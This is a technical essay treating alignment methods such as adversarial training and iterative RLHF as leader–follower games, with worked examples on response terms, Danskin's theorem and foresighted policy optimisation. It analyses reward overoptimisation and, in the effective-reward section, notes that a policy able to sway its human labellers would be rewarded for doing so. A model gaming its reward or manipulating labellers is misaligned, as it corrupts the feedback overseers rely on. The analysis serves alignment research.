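# Alignment methods as leader–follower games: what is lost when they are trained as a single objective

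## Leader–follower problems and the ways of reducing them to one objective

In a leader–follower problem, two parties, each with its own objective, choose in a fixed order. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds in whatever way best serves its own objective, so a sensible leader works out the response before committing. Governments face such problems whenever they set policy for people who will adjust to it. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe models in which farmers receive a subsidy for keeping their fertiliser use within a set range, and pollution falls even though the farmers still pursue profit. Game theorists call a leader–follower problem a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival.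 Mathematicians call the leader's task bilevel optimisation.

Many techniques for aligning AI systems, or making them behave as people intend, contain two optimisers in a leader–follower relation. Developers harden a model against an attacker, and the attacker looks for new weak points. They train a chatbot to score well with a learned model that rates answers, then retrain the rating model on the chatbot's new answers. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts such methods partly by timing, separating simultaneous play from play with an explicit order of moves, which brings in commitment and bilevel optimisation.

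Training code usually optimises a single loss, which is a single-level surrogate for the bilevel problem. The surrogate holds the follower fixed, lets it change without the leader taking that into account, or replaces it with a formula. Sometimes this simplification loses nothing, but it can also lead the leader to an entirely wrong solution. Basic calculus is enough to distinguish many of these cases.

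### What each player takes as given

Write x for the leader's choice and y for the follower's, F(x, y) for the leader's loss and f(x, y) for the follower's. The follower's best response, y*(x), is the y that minimises f for the given x. The leader's bilevel problem is then

minimise F(x, y*(x)) over x,

an optimisation problem whose value at every candidate x depends on the solution of another optimisation problem. A choice of x that solves it, together with the reply it draws, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) from which neither player gains by deviating while the other stays put. The follower best-responds in both. The difference lies in what the leader takes as given: the follower's choice at a Nash equilibrium, the follower's rule for choosing at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

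Von Stackelberg's example of two firms shows that the order of moves can change what each player earns. Suppose the firms produce amounts x and y at no cost and sell at a price of 1 − x − y. If they choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9 at the Nash equilibrium. If one firm commits first, its rival's best response is y*(x) = (1 − x)/2. The leader then does best by producing x = 1/2, which earns it 1/8 and reduces its rival's profit to 1/16.

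A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, so that f = −F, and general-sum if this need not hold. The firms play a general-sum game because both would gain from a higher price. In machine learning, x and y are usually neural network parameters, and the follower "sees" x only in the sense that the loss it minimises depends on x.

In alignment, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π over outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a second model, the reward model r, to these comparisons so that it scores answers, and then they train the policy to score well on r. The fitting step commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer whose reward is one point higher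 than another's therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) writes the policy's objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between π and a reference model, a measure of how far apart the two output distributions are. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, and a larger β penalises divergence more heavily.

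In RLHF, either the policy or the reward can be modelled as the leader, and this choice changes the solution. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's answers, the policy moves first, because its behaviour determines the data from which the reward model learns. Gauthier and colleagues set the game up this way. If developers choose a reward by anticipating the policy that training on it will produce, the reward moves first. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) analyse this arrangement in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*.

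### The value of commitment

*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) uses a two-by-two game to show the value of moving first. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, and here larger numbers are better.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down in either column. If both players move at once, the row player therefore plays Up, and the column player plays Left, the best response to Up. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the row player 2.

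If the row player commits to Down and the column player can see this, the column player's best response is Right, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the row player gets 3. The row player does better with the same payoff table, even though Down is worse than Up in every column, because committing to Down leads the follower to choose a column that is better for the row player. This works only if the commitment is binding. If the row player could still switch after the column player had chosen Right, it would switch to Up, and a column player who expected this would choose Left.

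The row player can do better still by committing to a lottery, playing Up with probability p. Left then gives the column player p and Right gives 1 − p, so the column player picks Right as long as p is below 1/2. The row player's payoff against Right is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which grows with p. At p = 1/2 the column player is indifferent, and the row player gets 3.5 if the column player still picks Right.

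This calculation uses a general method, which is to find the leader's best mixture for each possible follower reply, among the mixtures that make that reply optimal, and then keep the best of the results. Left is optimal when p is at least 1/2 and yields the leader at most 2; Right is optimal when p is at most 1/2 and yields at most 3.5. With finitely many actions and one follower, each search is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, build on this work by letting the leader also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. Continuous bilevel problems are much harder to solve. Even with linear objectives and constraints at both levels they are NP-hard, as Pujara and Sinha note, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

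If the follower always has a single best response, a leader that moves first can get at least its Nash equilibrium payoff. It can commit to its own part of the equilibrium, knowing the follower will respond with the other part, or choose a different commitment if that gives it more. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) cites this result from Başar and Olsder's textbook as a reason to train one player as a leader. The follower has no such guarantee. In the game above, it gets 1 both at the Nash equilibrium and when the leader commits to Down, but only 1/2 when the leader commits to the even mixture.

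### When the follower is indifferent

The figure of 3.5 assumes that the column player chooses Right when p = 1/2, where it earns 1/2 from either column. If it chooses Left instead, the row player gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1.5, which is less than it gets at the Nash equilibrium.

Optimisers have two ways of handling a follower with several equally good replies. The optimistic formulation assumes the follower picks the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic formulation assumes it picks the worst. In this game, the leader gets 3.5 under the optimistic formulation. The pessimistic problem has no exact solution because the leader can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but never reach it. The leader gets 3.49 at p = 0.49 and 3.499 at p = 0.499, but its payoff drops sharply at p = 1/2.

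Pujara and Sinha give conditions under which each formulation has a solution. The pessimistic one needs the follower's set of best responses to be lower semi-continuous, which roughly means that no best response appears suddenly as the leader's choice changes. The example with no solution violates this condition, because Left is a best response at p = 1/2 but not at any smaller p. The optimistic problem is also easier to compute. When the follower's problem is convex and well behaved, its optimality conditions can be added to the leader's problem as ordinary constraints. The pessimistic problem also requires a search for the best response that is worst for the leader, so it in effect has three levels.

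Definitions differ on which reply the follower gives when it has several best replies. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, define a Stackelberg equilibrium by the best reply that is worst for the leader, while work on commitment in finite games usually lets the follower break ties in the leader's favour. Machine learning work mostly avoids the choice by assuming that the best reply is unique. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) describes the formulation with a single reply function y(x) as one of the most widely used, especially since recent advances in machine learning, and the pessimistic model, which assumes the worst reply for the leader, as comparatively neglected. This neglect is a little uncomfortable for safety work, because large neural networks can generally fit the same training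 data equally well in many ways, and training need not settle on the one that a designer would have picked.

### The response term

With a unique and smooth best response, the leader can descend its true loss L(x) = F(x, y*(x)) by following the gradient. By the chain rule,

dL/dx = ∂F/∂x + (dy*/dx)ᵀ ∂F/∂y, evaluated at y = y*(x).

The direct term, ∂F/∂x, is the gradient the leader would compute if the follower's choice were constant. The remainder, the response term, is the rate at which the follower's choice changes as the leader moves, multiplied by the rate at which the leader's objective changes with that choice. Gauthier and colleagues call the response term the parameter-steering gradient when the leader is a policy and the follower is its reward model.

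The follower's optimality condition supplies dy*/dx. At a best response without constraints, ∂f/∂y = 0, and this stays true as x changes. Differentiating the condition with respect to x gives

dy*/dx = −[∂²f/∂y²]⁻¹ ∂²f/∂y∂x.

*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by assuming that f is strongly convex in y, meaning that its curvature in y stays above some fixed positive number. The minimiser is then unique and the matrix has an inverse. The formula can still fail if the follower is constrained. In one of the paper's examples, the follower minimises (x − y)² but must keep y between 1/2 and 1. Its best reply is y = 1/2 when x is below 1/2, and y = x when x is between 1/2 and 1. The leader's loss therefore has a kink at x = 1/2 and no derivative there.

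A general-sum example in which each player chooses one number shows what the response term does. Let the leader choose x to minimise (x − 1)² + y², and the follower choose y to minimise (y − x)². The follower's best response is y*(x) = x, so the leader's true loss is (x − 1)² + x², which has its minimum of 1/2 at x = 1/2. The leader's gradient is the sum of the direct term, 2(x − 1), and the response term, 1 · 2y = 2x. This sum is 4x − 2, which is zero at x = 1/2.

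Suppose now that training alternates between two steps. The follower copies the current x exactly, then the leader takes a gradient step with y held constant. The leader's step uses only the gradient 2(x − 1), so it stops at x = 1. The follower settles at y = 1, and the loss is 1, twice the optimum. Recomputing the follower more often or more accurately would not help, because it is already exact. The pair (1, 1) is the Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best response to the other's. The leader stays there because its step ignores the fact that lowering x would also lower y.

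Putting the response term back takes a lot of computation in large models. The matrix of second derivatives has a row and a column for each of the follower's parameters, so a follower with a billion parameters has a matrix of 10¹⁸ entries. Zhang and colleagues review the approximations in use. The conjugate gradient method solves for the product of the matrix's inverse and a vector without forming the inverse. A Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum of matrix powers. The option that needs the least computation drops the follower's own curvature and keeps only that of an added quadratic penalty, so the matrix becomes a multiple of the identity. Unrolling differentiates through the steps of the follower's optimiser, and the memory or computation it needs grows with the number of steps.

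A damping constant controls how much of the follower's response the leader takes into account. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* adds this constant, λ, to the diagonal of the follower's matrix before inverting it. At λ = 0 the leader uses the whole response term, and as λ grows the term shrinks toward zero. In the general-sum example the follower's second derivative is 2, so λ = 2 halves the response term. The leader then stops at x = 2/3 with a true loss of about 0.56, which recovers most of what it lost by ignoring the response.

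### Zero-sum games and Danskin's theorem

Change the example so that the two players fight over one quantity. The leader minimises and the follower maximises

G(x, y) = (x − 1)² + 2xy − y².

The follower's condition 2x − 2y = 0 again gives y*(x) = x. Substituting it gives (x − 1)² + x², the same true loss as before, with the same optimum at x = 1/2. But the direct term is now 2(x − 1) + 2y, which at y = x equals 4x − 2, the full derivative. The response term is zero because ∂G/∂y is zero at the follower's maximum, where a small shift in y changes the leader's loss only to second order. The leader can therefore ignore that shift when it computes a gradient, and gradient steps against an exact follower find the optimum.

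The leader has to take small steps, because the gradients are equal only at the current x. If it instead fully minimises G against the current y before the follower replies, it moves to x = 1 − y. Starting from x = 0, x then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and the loss after each reply is 1. Freezing the follower permanently at y = 0 does no better. The leader then minimises (x − 1)² and settles at x = 1, where its loss appears to be zero but becomes 1 once the follower answers with y = 1.

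The general form of this result is due to John Danskin. Danskin (1967), in *The directional derivative*, studied functions F(x, y) in which x is a point of Euclidean space and y ranges over a compact set (in Euclidean space, a closed and bounded one). Danskin describes the motivating problem as a military one, in which engineers must build defences "in concrete" long before a battle, while the attacker plans with full knowledge of them.

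Danskin's theorem gives the derivative of φ(x), the maximum of G(x, y) over y in a set Y. It assumes that G is continuous, that Y is compact and does not depend on x, and that the gradient of G in x exists and is continuous in x and y together. Then φ has a derivative in every direction d, equal to the largest value of d · ∂G/∂x among the maximising y. If the maximiser y*(x) is unique, φ is differentiable at x and its gradient is the direct term alone, ∂G/∂x at (x, y*(x)). The theorem requires no convexity and no derivative in y. In the example, y ranges over the whole line, which is not compact, but limiting it to a large interval changes nothing near the solution. If G is also convex in x for every y, as in the version that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses, then φ is convex, and its subgradients (the slopes of the planes that touch it from below) are the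 weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers.

Each condition matters, including the requirement that Y stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues give a zero-sum problem in which the leader minimises and the follower maximises x² − xy − y², with both numbers between −1 and 1. The follower must choose y equal to x, so Y changes with x. They use the problem to show how a shared constraint makes an apparently convex problem non-convex. The constraint also gives the direct term the opposite sign from the true gradient. The leader's true loss is −x², with derivative −2x, while the direct term at y = x is 2x − y = x. A leader that uses the direct term for gradient descent therefore moves towards x = 0, where its true loss is highest.

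It also matters whether the maximiser is unique. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a founding paper on training image classifiers against worst-case inputs, drew a corollary from Danskin's theorem: stepping against any nonzero gradient taken at a maximiser reduces the worst-case loss. The corollary can fail when maximisers tie. Suppose the leader controls x₁ and x₂, the follower chooses y between −1 and 1, and the loss is G = x₁ + 2x₂y. The worst-case loss is then x₁ + 2|x₂|, and at the origin every y is a maximiser. Picking y = 1 gives the gradient (1, 2), and a step of size t against it leads to (−t, −2t), which raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 3t. Averaging the gradients at y = 1 and y = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step against that lowers the worst-case loss. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre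 and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to relying on a single worst-case example and proposed combining the gradients from several. The objection does not establish how often exact ties arise in practice, and the corollary holds when G is smooth and the maximiser is unique.

The zero-sum condition is the easiest to break without noticing. Fiez and colleagues point out that many adversarial training set-ups are in fact general-sum, often because designers add regularisers or other helpful terms to one player's loss. The effect depends on which player gets the extra term. A cost on x alone, added to the leader's loss, does no harm, because the follower's reply still satisfies ∂G/∂y = 0. But if a cost of y² is added to the follower's objective in the zero-sum example, and the leader's loss is unchanged, the follower replies with y = x/2. There ∂G/∂y equals x, so the response term no longer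 vanishes. Alternating training stops at x = 2/3, while the true optimum is now x = 4/7. The difference in loss is slight here, 0.444 against 0.429, but in a game with a stronger private term, training can end up as far from the optimum as it did in the general-sum example.

The response term also vanishes when leader and follower minimise the same loss, because ∂F/∂y is then zero at the follower's best response, as it is under pure conflict. More generally, it vanishes whenever F is a smooth function of x and f(x, y), so that the leader's loss depends on y only through the follower's loss. The term can remain when the leader's loss also depends on features of the reply that the follower does not optimise.

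### Four simplified followers

Training procedures simplify the follower in four main ways. A frozen follower keeps the same choice while the leader trains, as when developers train a model to refuse a fixed set of attacks. Alternating training recomputes the follower's choice between the leader's updates but omits the response term, as when developers periodically retrain a reward model on the policy's new answers. With a substituted follower, the leader's loss contains a formula for the follower's best response. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), this formula gives the policy's best response to a reward. A weakened follower solves its problem only roughly, or optimises a stand-in for its real objective, as when an attacker takes a single gradient step to find a damaging image.

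The two quadratic examples show how they differ. In the table below, the weakened follower starts each round at y = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 1/4, which brings it to y = x/2 in both games. Each loss is the leader's loss after the follower replies exactly.

| Follower during training | General-sum example | Zero-sum example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with response term | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 |
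| Frozen at y = 0 | x = 1, loss 1.00 | x = 1, loss 1.00 |
| Frozen at y = 1/2 | x = 1, loss 1.00 | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 |
| Alternating, small leader steps | x = 1, loss 1.00 | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 |
| Substituted, y = x | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 | x = 1/2, loss 0.50 |
| Weakened, no response term | x = 1, loss 1.00 | x = 2/3, loss 0.56 |
| Weakened, gradient through the step | x = 4/5, loss 0.68 | x = 4/7, loss 0.51 |

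**Freezing the follower** is exact if its best response does not depend on x, or if the leader's loss does not depend on y. In a zero-sum game, it can also be exact if the follower is frozen at its equilibrium choice, as the row for y = 1/2 shows. This works because G is convex in x and concave in y, so the Stackelberg solution is also a Nash equilibrium, which Fiez and colleagues note for convex–concave games generally. It has limited practical use, since finding the equilibrium choice means solving the game first. Without the convex–concave structure, freezing the follower at a best response to the leader's best choice can fail. For example, if the leader minimises and the follower maximises (x − y)², with both between −1 and 1, the leader's best choice is x = 0, with a loss of 1. If the follower is frozen at y = 1, one of its two best responses to that choice, the leader moves to x = 1,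 where the reply y = −1 gives it a loss of 4. If the leader instead trains against the worse of y = 1 and y = −1, it finds x = 0. So a fixed set of attacks can be enough if it contains the replies the attacker would really make and the leader trains against the worst of them, but it is hard to know whether a given set contains those replies.

Alternating training follows the true gradient where the response term is zero. Danskin's theorem shows that this holds in zero-sum games if the follower optimizes exactly, its feasible set is fixed and its best reply is unique. The other large class is games in which both players share an objective. Even with the true gradient, training can run into the usual problems of gradient descent, such as local minima. The follower must also adapt quickly enough to track the leader. In the algorithms of Fiez and colleagues, the leader learns on a slower timescale,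 so the follower has in effect already settled when the leader updates. Outside these two classes, more rounds do not reduce the error. If alternation converges, it reaches a point where the direct term is zero, which in a general-sum game may be far from the leader's optimum.

Substituting a formula for the follower's best response, y*(x), into the leader's loss keeps the whole response, because differentiating the loss also differentiates the formula. The reduction is exact if the formula is right for every x the leader might visit and the real follower reaches the optimum it describes. Few followers have a closed-form response. Without one, optimisers can still get a single-level problem by writing the requirement that y be optimal as a set of conditions. One method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained optimum. Pujara and Sinha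 warn that these require, for every constraint, that either the constraint binds or its multiplier is zero, which makes the new problem partly combinatorial even when both original levels were convex.

Another method adds a penalty for the follower's distance from optimality to the leader's objective, then minimises over x and y together. In the general-sum example, the follower's best attainable loss is zero, so the objective becomes (x − 1)² + y² + λ(y − x)². The solution is x = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), which is 1 with no penalty, 2/3 at λ = 1 and 0.52 at λ = 10, and approaches 1/2 as λ grows. Shen and colleagues used penalties because the follower in their problems is itself a reinforcement learner, whose objective is not convex. The formula for dy*/dx assumes a unique and stable reply, so it has no clear meaning there.

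A follower **weakened** to save compute is still exact if it reaches its best response. For example, suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most a fixed amount. If the loss is linear in that change, a single step that moves each pixel to its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign reaches the true maximum. A stand-in objective is also harmless if it has the same maximisers as the real one. Otherwise, the weakness damages the gradient more than the loss. In the zero-sum example, a follower that misses its best response by ε causes an error of only ε² in the leader's loss but 2ε in the leader's gradient, so noticeably wrong updates may barely show in the training curve.

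*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that Danskin's theorem requires an optimal inner solution, and describes a worse case in which a suboptimal one yields a gradient of zero, so training stalls. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but reports that in practice adversarial training still seems to produce robust classifiers, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Differentiating through the follower's step, as in the last row of the table, recovers part of what is lost in both examples, but it makes the leader optimal against the weak follower rather than the one it will face.

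## Retraining a reward model on the policy's own answers

Basic RLHF fits the reward model to comparisons of the starting policy's answers, then freezes it. As training makes the policy's answers less like the ones compared, the reward model becomes less accurate. Its scores keep rising while the quality that people perceive levels off or falls, a problem called overoptimisation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute it to reward models that can only approximate human preferences. Such a model has a different best fit for each distribution of answers, so the fit for the starting policy is generally wrong for later policies, even with unlimited data.

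In iterative RLHF, developers keep retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers, which makes the policy the leader. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Makar-Limanov and colleagues introduced this formulation in 2024 with STA-RLHF (Stackelberg aligned RLHF), which uses a nested gradient algorithm but does not derive a formula for the response term. Other work reverses the order, so that the leader chooses the reward.

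Standard iterative RLHF alternates between training the policy to get high scores and training the reward model to score accurately. These objectives make it a general-sum game, so the response term need not be zero.

### An example with answer length

Suppose that answers differ only in their length L, and that their true utility is U(L) = 4L − L², which peaks at 4 when L = 2 and falls to zero at L = 4. The reward model gives an answer the score φL, which can rise or fall with length but cannot peak at an intermediate length. Developers fit φ by least squares at the policy's current length, which gives φ*(L) = U(L)/L = 4 − L. The policy maximises φL − L²/8, where L²/8 stands in for the KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces to a quadratic term for a very narrow Gaussian policy and a standard Gaussian reference.

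If developers fit the reward model once, at L = 1, then φ = 3 and the policy moves to L = 4φ = 12. The score there is 36, but the true utility is −96.

With alternating training and small policy steps, the policy follows the direct term, φ − L/4. Retraining keeps φ at 4 − L, so this term equals 4 − 5L/4, which is zero at L = 3.2. Retraining avoids the disaster, but the utility is only 2.56. At this point φ is 0.8, so the score is 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, which equals the true utility. Checking the reward model on the policy's current answers would therefore show no error. The error is in the slope, which the policy's gradient uses. The score rises by 0.8 per unit of length, while true utility falls by 2.4.

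The response term is the rate at which φ changes with length (−1) times the rate at which the score changes with φ (L), which gives −L. Adding this to the direct term gives 4 − 9L/4, which is zero at L = 16/9, or about 1.78, so the policy settles there.

| Training | Length | True utility | Utility minus length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model frozen at φ = 3 | 12 | −96 | −114 |
| Alternating, small policy steps | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.28 |
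| With the response term | 1.78 | 3.95 | 3.56 |
| Highest possible utility | 2 | 4 | 3.50 |

The response term helps because the retrained reward model scores the policy's actual answer correctly, so the leader's full objective is true utility minus the length cost. More generally, if a reward model includes an adjustable constant and developers fit it by least squares without regularisation, its errors average to zero over the policy's answers, so the policy's average score after retraining equals its average true utility. The argument doesn't carry over directly to human comparisons, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores.

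However, the response term doesn't always produce higher utility. If the length penalty were L²/2, alternating training would stop at the best length, L = 2, while a policy with the response term would stop at 1.33, with a utility of 3.56. Developers who can tune the penalty against true utility may therefore get a good result without the response term, but they first need a way to measure true utility.

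### The response term as an extra reward

A real policy gives many different answers, and its response term takes a more informative form. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters and a an answer, leaving out the prompt. The policy maximises

J(θ, φ) = E[r_φ(a)] − β KL,

where the average E runs over answers from the policy. The reward model minimises E[ℓ(a; φ)] plus a regulariser, where ℓ could be half the squared difference between r_φ(a) and the true utility U(a). By the chain rule, the leader's full gradient is

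dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ḡ, with ḡ = E[∂r_φ(a)/∂φ].

The vector ḡ measures how the policy's average score changes with the reward model's parameters φ. The KL penalty does not depend on φ, so it contributes nothing to ḡ.

The remaining piece is dφ*/dθ. By the general formula for a follower's response, it is minus the inverse of H, the reward model's matrix of second derivatives, times the mixed derivative of its loss. The policy enters that loss only through the probabilities of the answers. For any quantity q(a) that does not itself depend on θ, the derivative of E[q(a)] with respect to θ is E[q(a) ∂log π(a)/∂θ]. Applying this identity to ∂ℓ/∂φ gives

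dφ*/dθ = E[I(a) (∂log π(a)/∂θ)ᵀ], with I(a) = −H⁻¹ ∂ℓ(a; φ*)/∂φ.

Statisticians call I(a) an influence function. It is the rate at which the fitted parameters change when one data point, here the answer a, gets slightly more weight.

The ordinary policy gradient comes from the same identity with the score in place of q, so the two terms combine:

dJ/dθ = E[(r_φ*(a) + ⟨ḡ, I(a)⟩) ∂log π(a)/∂θ] − β ∂KL/∂θ.

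Gauthier and colleagues call the sum in round brackets the effective reward. It is the answer's current score plus a bonus for how much training on that answer would raise the policy's average score. A developer could in principle keep an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and change only the reward.

In the length example, ḡ = L and H = L², so the bonus for an answer of length a is −(φa − U(a))a/L. The table shows three possible answers when alternating training has converged to L = 3.2.

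| Length of answer | True utility | Score | Bonus | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | +1.5 | 3.1 |
| 3.2 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 | −4.0 | −0.8 |

The score ranks the answers from longest to shortest, and the effective reward reverses the order. Training on a short answer, whose score is too low, would raise φ, while training on a long answer would lower it. The bonus favours better answers here because the labels are accurate. If the policy could also sway the people who supply the labels, the bonus would reward it for doing so.

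The derivation also works for pairwise comparisons, where the reward model learns from the policy's answer paired with one from a reference policy. In this case, the influence function contains the reward model's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that the first answer wins minus the true probability.

### Alignment collapse

Standard iterative RLHF omits the response term and so fails to reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". To explain it, they split the reward model's score into true utility and an error. The policy's gradient follows both, so the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, especially where the reward model has little data. Retraining may correct the error there, but by then the policy has moved, and its next steps lead into another region with little data.

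They also prove that a linear reward model can learn very little from retraining. In their setting, an answer is a list of numbers, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the policy faces a quadratic cost. In each round the policy moves to its exact optimum, which is a multiple of the current weights, and the reward model takes a small gradient step on that one answer. The step adds a multiple of the answer to the weights, so it changes their size but never their direction. The policy therefore stays on the line defined by the initial weights. Under the conditions of the theorem, it settles past the best point on that line, and if the initial weights are random, the true optimum almost never lies on the line. This happens even though the feedback is perfectly accurate, because it concerns only answers the policy already gives.

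"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these outcomes. In the length example, alternating training still keeps 64 per cent of the attainable utility and does far better than a frozen reward model. How much utility is lost depends on how badly the reward model fits and how strongly the penalty restrains the policy.

### What retraining leaves unchanged

The gap between L = 3.2 and L = 1.78 is an instance of the distinction in supervised learning between performatively stable and performatively optimal models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A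 model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

The main example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is 1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how far the forecast moves the outcome. Under squared error, the stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the stable forecast is 75 per cent, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, but heads comes up only 77 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is less accurate but has the lower loss (0.183 against 0.188), because exaggerating the chance of heads makes the outcome more predictable. A forecast can therefore reduce loss by changing the outcome as well as by describing it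 accurately.

In iterative RLHF, the reacting world is the reward model. At length L = 3.2 the policy induces φ = 0.8, and no other length does better against that φ, so the point is stable. The optimal point, L = 1.78, is not stable, because it induces φ = 2.22, and a policy that took this φ as fixed would move to L = 8.9. To keep the better outcome, the leader must pass up an immediate gain every time, as the row player does by committing to Down in the two-by-two game.

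Retraining may not even reach the stable point. If the policy in the length example fully optimises against each new reward model, each round changes the length from L to 4(4 − L). A starting length of 3.1 becomes 3.6, then 1.6, then 9.6, moving further from the stable point of 3.2 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated full retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions does not hold. They also analyse taking one gradient step per round, which needs less computation and corresponds to the small steps that lead to L = 3.2 in the example.

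How much worse a stable point is than an optimal one depends on the same quantities. Perdomo and colleagues show that all stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the reaction is limited. In the length example, raising the length penalty from L²/8 to L²/2 reduces the distance between the two points from 1.42 to 0.67. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can be far from optimal outside such conditions, and they develop algorithms that directly minimise the loss after the reaction. There can also be several stable points, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so where retraining stops may depend on where it began.

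### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose restoring the response term with foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds a correction, multiplied by a coefficient γ, to each answer's score. They give three forms of FPO.

| Form | Correction for answer a | Inverts H | Uses true utility to compute the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ⟨ḡ, I(a)⟩ | Yes | Yes |
| Relaxed | −(r_φ(a) − U(a)) ‖∂r_φ(a)/∂φ‖² | No | Yes |
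| Lookahead | latest score of a − previous score of a | No | No |

The relaxed form replaces the exact form's H with the identity matrix and its average gradient ḡ with the gradient of the answer's own score. It also uses the current reward model instead of a fully retrained one. The result is a penalty on answers that the reward model overrates and a bonus for those it underrates. Both are larger where the score is more sensitive to the parameters. This matches TracIn, an existing method that estimates the effect of a training example from a single gradient step.

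Replacing H discards the scale of the response, so developers have to recover it by tuning γ. In the length example, γ = 0.32 brings the policy to L = 1.78, but γ = 0.1 leaves it at 2.27 and γ = 1 takes it to 1.33. More fundamentally, the relaxed form requires the true utility of every candidate answer, and developers who had that could train the policy on it directly, without a reward model. The relaxed form is therefore useful mainly for testing whether the response term matters.

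The lookahead form is the one developers could use. If the reward model takes one gradient step on an answer, that answer's score changes by approximately the relaxed correction times the learning rate. Developers can therefore estimate the correction by comparing two successive versions of the reward model, without an oracle (a source of true preferences). People still have to label the data for retraining. For comparisons, the method estimates the reward model's overconfidence from the change in the score difference between two answers.

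In practice, training on other answers makes the two versions differ, and the approximation then does not move the stable point to the optimal one, as the length example shows. Once training comes to rest, successive reward models are identical, so the lookahead correction is zero for every answer and L = 3.2 remains a resting point for any γ. The correction can still change the path that training takes while the reward model is changing.

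### Tests of FPO

In Gauthier and colleagues' controlled experiment, each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space. True utility was a smooth peak of height 10 around one target point, and the reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. Standard iterative RLHF first moved towards the target, then drifted away. Relaxed FPO, which had access to the true utility, ended close to the target. Both results held over five random seeds.

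Two variations on this experiment suggest simpler remedies. With hidden layers of 256 units instead of 32, standard training largely avoided the collapse. Enlarging the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not consistently help, but keeping every sample from the run also brought the small network close to the optimum.

The length example shows why capacity and old data can replace foresight. If the reward model has a second term, in L², and developers keep data from two different lengths, least squares recovers 4L − L² exactly. Further data from the policy no longer change the fit, so the response term is zero and ordinary training reaches L = 1.78 without foresight. With only one parameter, old data would not be enough, because no single slope is right for every length.

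The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points along one training run, and it failed at all of them, with eigenvalues of H as low as −10.2. The corrections computed with the inverse of H and with the identity in its place still had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, which suggests that the simplification changes the correction's direction only slightly. But where H has negative eigenvalues, the reward model is not at a minimum, and the formula with the inverse no longer describes how a best response would move.

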